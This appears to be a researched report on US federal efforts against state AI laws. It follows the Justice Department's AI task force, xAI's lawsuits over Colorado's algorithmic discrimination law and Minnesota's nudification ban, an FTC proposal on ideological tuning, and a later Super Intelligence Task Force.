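Sacks expected free speech claims to do better, and a 2024 ruling supported him. A federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A state can usually make a company disclose plain facts about its product, but it has more trouble making the company speak on contested subjects. The appeals court's rulings bind the federal trial judges in California who would hear a challenge to SB 53. A company could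 argue that publishing a safety plan also forces it to speak on a contested subject, because people disagree about how dangerous AI is. California could reply that the plan only describes what the company does.

In an early industry challenge to a state AI law, xAI sued in December 2025 over California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish information about their training data. A district judge refused to suspend the law during the case, and xAI appealed, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026).

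The department also has its own problem with free speech claims, because the speech belongs to the companies. The federal government usually cannot sue a state for violating someone else's constitutional rights unless Congress has authorized it to. The department can much more easily back a company that has already sued.

### Colorado: the department joins xAI

On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to stop Colorado from enforcing its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on June 30. The company argued that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied people equal protection of the laws.

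The department moved to intervene on April 24. Cooper and colleagues, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, noted that its complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states. The complaint rested on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and made two arguments.

One of the department's arguments was that Colorado's law compelled companies to discriminate. Because the law covered unintended unequal results, the department said, companies could protect themselves only by adjusting results by sex or race, which would itself be discrimination.

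Federal employment law has used a similar test since 1971, and the Supreme Court has never held it unconstitutional. An employer can often pass it by dropping a requirement that has little to do with the job, without giving anyone points for their sex. The department's argument would put the federal rule in doubt too, which the administration might welcome, since Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give such rules a low priority. Some conservative judges have been skeptical of the test for years, so the argument was a serious one, but the department was asking a court to go further than the Supreme Court had.

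The other argument was that Colorado authorized discrimination. The law exempted AI systems that companies used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exemption is awkward in a law against discrimination, but it applied only to Colorado's law. An employer whose software turned people away because of their race would still have violated federal law.

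The Justice Department may have chosen an equal protection claim because it made joining the lawsuit easier. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private suit over unequal treatment by race, religion, sex or national origin, after certifying that the case is of general public importance. No matching provision covers suits about free speech or interstate commerce. The judge could have let the department join on another ground, but the 1964 law gave it a clearer right to take part.

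#### Was it the task force's work?

The Justice Department (2026) did not mention the task force when it announced the intervention. When Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work, the department did not immediately reply. Cooper and colleagues said the intervention "could well be" a result of the December order.

The announcement gives some reason to doubt it. The first official it quotes is Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division, which Bondi's memo does not list among the offices that supply the task force's members. But the announcement also quotes Brett Shumate, then head of the Civil Division, which is on the list. Either division could have brought this case even if the task force had never existed.

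Even people who followed the subject closely disagreed about whether the threat in the December order had been carried out. Dhillon called the intervention the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case, according to Fox News. But in June, Levy reported for the Associated Press that the White House had not indicated that it had gone to court against a state's AI law to enforce the order. Both can be right if joining a company's suit is different from bringing one, or if the Colorado case was not part of enforcing the order.

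#### How each side reacted

Administration officials described the case mainly as a fight over ideology. Dhillon said it was illegal for states to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", and Sacks posted that AI models should not have to alter truthful output to comply with DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Only Shumate emphasized the economic argument, saying that success in the AI race depended on removing barriers to innovation.

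Colorado said almost nothing. A spokesman for Attorney General Phil Weiser told reporters that the office would "do our talking in our court papers", according to the Miami Herald. Weiser had to defend a law he had criticized. He and Governor Polis had warned that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" would make it harder to build a strong technology sector. Weiser had therefore endorsed the supporters' main argument before the department sued, but the department did not use it in its complaint.

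Private lawyers focused more on what might come next. Cooper and colleagues expected other companies to consider suing, now that they knew the federal government might back them. In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, Proskauer told employers that the law would impose "a host of onerous requirements" on them if it took effect unchanged. A delay would have helped many of those clients almost as much as a win in court.

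### The order of April 27 and Colorado's new law

Three days after the department intervened, Judge Cyrus Chung temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) reported that his order covered any violation up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continued.

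Chung's order followed a deal between the parties, though the headline makes it sound like a defeat for the state. According to Cooper and colleagues, xAI agreed to wait to request the injunction until Weiser had finished writing rules under the law, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the request. The order seems to have put that agreement into effect, and it is not evidence that Chung thought the law unconstitutional. Weiser gave up very little, since the law was not yet in force and the legislature was about to rewrite it.

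The legislature replaced the law before any court ruled on the department's arguments. Sequeira reported in July that lawmakers had repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination and that the new version focuses on technology used in "consequential decisions" about consumers. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the new version judges bias in housing, jobs and lending by existing federal and state civil rights laws. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027 (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

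#### Did the lawsuit cause the repeal?

AI Law Wiki describes the new law as a response to the concerns that xAI and the department had raised. The timing fits that description, as does lawmakers' removal of the provision that the department had challenged.

But Colorado lawmakers had plenty of reasons to rewrite the law that spring without pressure from Washington. They had been trying to fix it since 2025, when they could not agree on changes and postponed it instead. The governor had had reservations since the day he signed it, and employers disliked it. On the day the department intervened, the Miami Herald reported that a reform bill was only days away. The state's regular session ends in May, so legislators had a few weeks to act before the law took effect on June 30.

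The suit more likely affected how the rewrite turned out. Colorado's lawmakers had failed to agree before, and a federal challenge may have persuaded a few holdouts that they would lose the law anyway if they refused to compromise. It may also have led lawmakers to cut more than they had planned. Comparing the final text with the drafts that circulated before April 9 would test this. The suit changed little if those drafts had already dropped the ban on unintentional discrimination, but the department was responsible for a good part of the change if the ban disappeared only after April 24.

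### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Unlike Colorado's law, which had few enthusiastic defenders by 2026, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" had almost no opponents. Legislators passed it 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The law, HF 1606, bars anyone who runs a website, app or other software from letting users make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo does not. It took effect on August 1, 2026. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation, and victims can also sue for damages.

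xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. Its chatbot, Grok, comes with an image generator that people have used to make such pictures. The company says that it forbids this and has sued users who got around its safeguards. It objects that under the Minnesota law a platform is liable even if it did not know what the user was doing.

On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law immediately. He noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, then asked for emergency relief three days before it took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case page kept by the lawyer Pamela Chestek.

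#### The department's statement of interest

On August 18, the day before the next hearing, the department filed a statement of interest, which let it give its views without joining the case. It said that it shared Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery but objected to how the state had written the law. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* describes the department's main argument, a comparison with federal law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025, applies to people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and covers images of adults only when they have not consented. Minnesota's ban has none of these limits. The department said Minnesota's definition of an intimate part could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

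This is a reasonable criticism of the drafting. A state that restricts speech because of its content generally has to show that a narrower law would not achieve its goal, and the federal statute is one such law. But states may usually ban more than Congress has, so Minnesota's law is not invalid just because it goes further. Minnesota can also argue that the federal law has a different purpose. It punishes people who publish the images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint, while the state wants to stop anyone from making them.

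The department also made the patchwork argument, citing executive orders that call for one national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones". That argument has little bearing on whether Minnesota's law violates free speech. It was also an odd argument to make in this case, because no other state had passed such a ban.

Gizmodo noted in *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* that the department stopped short of asking Frank to grant the injunction. The department's lawyers may have had doubts about xAI's delay, or the administration may not have wanted to ask a court directly to let nudification tools back into the state.

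Press accounts of the filing do not mention the task force, but the task force's link to this filing is closer than its link to the Colorado case. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed the statement. His post makes him the task force's vice chair, though he may not have signed in that role.

#### The arguments in court

Robert Dunn, xAI's lawyer, told the court that the law made no exception for consent, art or parody. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," he said. He suggested that Minnesota could fix the law by focusing on consent and distribution, and by protecting platforms that act in good faith.

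Janine Kimble, an assistant attorney general, answered that a company's terms of service do not prevent the harm. xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of users who made such images, and it could act only after someone had seen an image and complained. This was the more practical of the two arguments. A rule against distribution would help a victim whose image had spread, but it would come too late to stop a classmate from making the image.

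Attorney General Keith Ellison had filed his own brief on the same day as the department. *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) concentrates on the claim that xAI faced no irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. Ellison also stressed the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that he said such software produces. His point was hard to reconcile with Sacks's promise on child safety, because xAI was asking the court to suspend the ban, which would also remove the protection it gives children.

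#### A loss for xAI, then a win

Frank denied the injunction on September 4. He again blamed xAI's delay and found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favor. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted that he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) counted the ruling as the company's second defeat.

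xAI appealed that day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the ban on hold while it considers the appeal. The article MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), from Reuters, reports that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and described its safeguards as "rigorous". The court gave no reasons. Its order was one sentence long, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which adds that Minnesota will keep defending the law.

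Appeals courts normally consider whether a challenger is likely to win before they suspend a state law, so the judges probably saw some merit in the free speech claim. Nobody can tell from the court's one sentence whether the department's filing influenced them. The ruling is still the best result so far for the administration's side, because the court stopped an unwilling state from enforcing an AI law, whereas Colorado had consented.

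### The predictions and the record

The table compares the grounds available to the task force with those that xAI and the department used.

| Legal ground | Named in Bondi's memo? | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate commerce | Yes | xAI raised it, but the department did not | Not among xAI's claims, though the department warned about 50 different standards |
| Preemption by federal law | Yes | Neither raised it | Not among xAI's claims, though the department compared the ban with narrower federal laws |
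| Free speech | No | xAI raised it | xAI's only claim |
| Equal protection | No | Both raised it | Not among xAI's claims |

Neither case has produced a reasoned ruling on any of these grounds, so the skeptics have not yet been proved right about the law. They do seem to have been right that the department doubted its own chances. In Colorado, xAI had already put the interstate commerce argument before the judge, and the department chose not to make it. The 1964 statute may explain part of that choice, but a department confident in the argument could have tried it.

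Bullock thought the task force would probably challenge California's SB 53, and the task force's supporters complained about that law more than about almost any other. The department has not publicly challenged SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Both of its cases concern laws that xAI chose to fight, and neither law is much like the safety rules for large models that started the argument about a patchwork of state laws. For a company that already publishes safety plans, the damage to its reputation from suing over SB 53 might outweigh the paperwork it would avoid. If no company sues, the department would have to find a claim of its own.

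### The missing list of state laws

The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws was meant to guide the choice of cases. Cooper and colleagues noted that the list had still not appeared by April 29, five days after the Justice Department entered the Colorado case.

Commerce does not seem to have published the list later either. Neither Sequeira's report in July on another part of the December order nor The Next Web's account of the Minnesota filing in August mentions one, though it would have been relevant to both. When Sequeira's news service asked the FTC that month which state and city laws it thought violated federal law, the agency did not respond.

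The delay in publishing the list did not stop the department from going to court, since the December order had already named Colorado's law, and Minnesota's governor did not sign the nudification ban until two months after the list was due. The delay matters more to states and companies. With a published list, a legislature would know which of its laws were at risk and could respond. Without one, any state AI law might be next, and critics who accuse the administration of intimidation could say it benefits from the uncertainty. But the administration also missed deadlines on the broadband rules, which suggests it was simply slow to carry out an order that gave its agencies a lot of difficult work.

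### The July proposal on ideology in AI

On July 1, almost four months late, the FTC released a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Tech Policy Press reported that this surprised some observers, who had assumed the FTC would drop the idea after Colorado repealed the provision that inspired it.

The FTC warned that companies may be deceiving customers if they secretly tune an AI to serve an ideological goal. It extended this theory to tuning that a state law requires, which is a much weaker argument. A company that told customers it had adjusted its system to comply with a Colorado law would not be deceiving them, so it could obey both the state and the FTC. The agency would have to show that such disclosure is impossible or inadequate. A policy statement also mainly announces how an agency intends to enforce the law and does not have the force of a regulation.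 The courts would decide whether a state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

Opponents made similar objections before comments closed on July 31. EPIC (2026), the privacy group, argued that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law, and that the FTC lacks the authority to preempt state laws. A joint comment from EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and other advocates added a free speech objection. It argued that the proposal would make the FTC "an arbiter" of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposal's vagueness would let officials pressure companies informally. This objection applies Sacks's favorite legal argument to the administration itself, since any First Amendment limit on a state's power to dictate what AI models produce would also limit a federal agency's power.

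Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, found that even some supporters of preemption feared the proposal would threaten free speech or not work in practice. The consultant Noah Kenney, who responded to the FTC's request for comments, told Sequeira that the proposal's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption", especially combined with the task force.

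Tyler Thompson, a technology lawyer in Denver, took it more seriously. He thought it was "huge news" that a company could face a deception claim over how it adjusts a model. He also predicted that the federal campaign would steer states toward narrower subjects with support in both parties, such as deepfakes, children's safety and data centers. Legislators may do that, but these subjects are less safe from federal challenge than they seem. Minnesota had chosen such a subject, with almost unanimous support, and the department filed against it six weeks later.

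### From state laws to AI misuse

By autumn the department's public statements had moved away from state laws. Todd Blanche was still acting attorney general at the end of June but had become attorney general by September 29, when Charles quoted him as saying of new AI laws, "We don't need it." Six days earlier, 26 attorneys general had asked Congress to pass such laws. Blanche preferred cautious enforcement of existing laws, which is defensible for hacking and fraud but less convincing for harms that no existing law addresses, such as a developer's failure to test a model before releasing it.

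In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States ahead in AI, as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported. "Super intelligence", or SI, seems to be the administration's new name for advanced AI in general. A month later, the Justice Department formed its second AI task force, the Super Intelligence Task Force, to work with the White House group, which Jay Clayton chairs.

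The new task force has different targets. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), based on the department's news release, lists foreign governments, international criminal organizations, and people or companies that use the technology for fraud or other crimes, but not state legislatures. Woodward leads the group with Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general, who said the department should also make sure companies have "vigorous internal controls" so that the technology behaves as intended.

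In that comment, Weiss sounded a little like a supporter of SB 53, and the department went further in December. *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026) announced standards that prosecutors will use to judge how well a company that develops or uses AI polices itself. Weiss encouraged companies to limit what their AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing". Illinois and California both passed laws in 2026 on outside checks of AI.

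The resemblance is limited because ignoring the federal guidance breaks no law. A developer that does so only risks harsher treatment if prosecutors investigate it for something else, whereas it can be punished simply for ignoring the Illinois law. Still, the guidance makes it harder for the administration to argue that outside testing is in itself a needless burden. Its better argument is that the federal government, rather than the states, should set such expectations.

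### Does the older task force still exist?

The January task force probably still exists, at least on paper. The department has not announced that it closed it or merged it into the new one, and neither the November release nor the December guidance mentions it. The January memo was still on the department's website in August, in a list titled *Select Publications*, though agencies often leave old documents online. More important, the December order requires the attorney general to have such a task force. Blanche could let it sit idle, but he could not properly abolish it while Trump's order stands.

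It is unclear whether anyone is working for the task force. Bondi, who created it, has left, and so has Shumate, whose division was to supply some of its lawyers. Woodward now helps lead a second task force, and the department is short of lawyers. The last public sign of activity against a state AI law is the statement he signed in August. The older task force may never have done anything beyond letting its name be used in a threat. Its members may instead be preparing a case against California, since the department does not have to announce a lawsuit until it files one.
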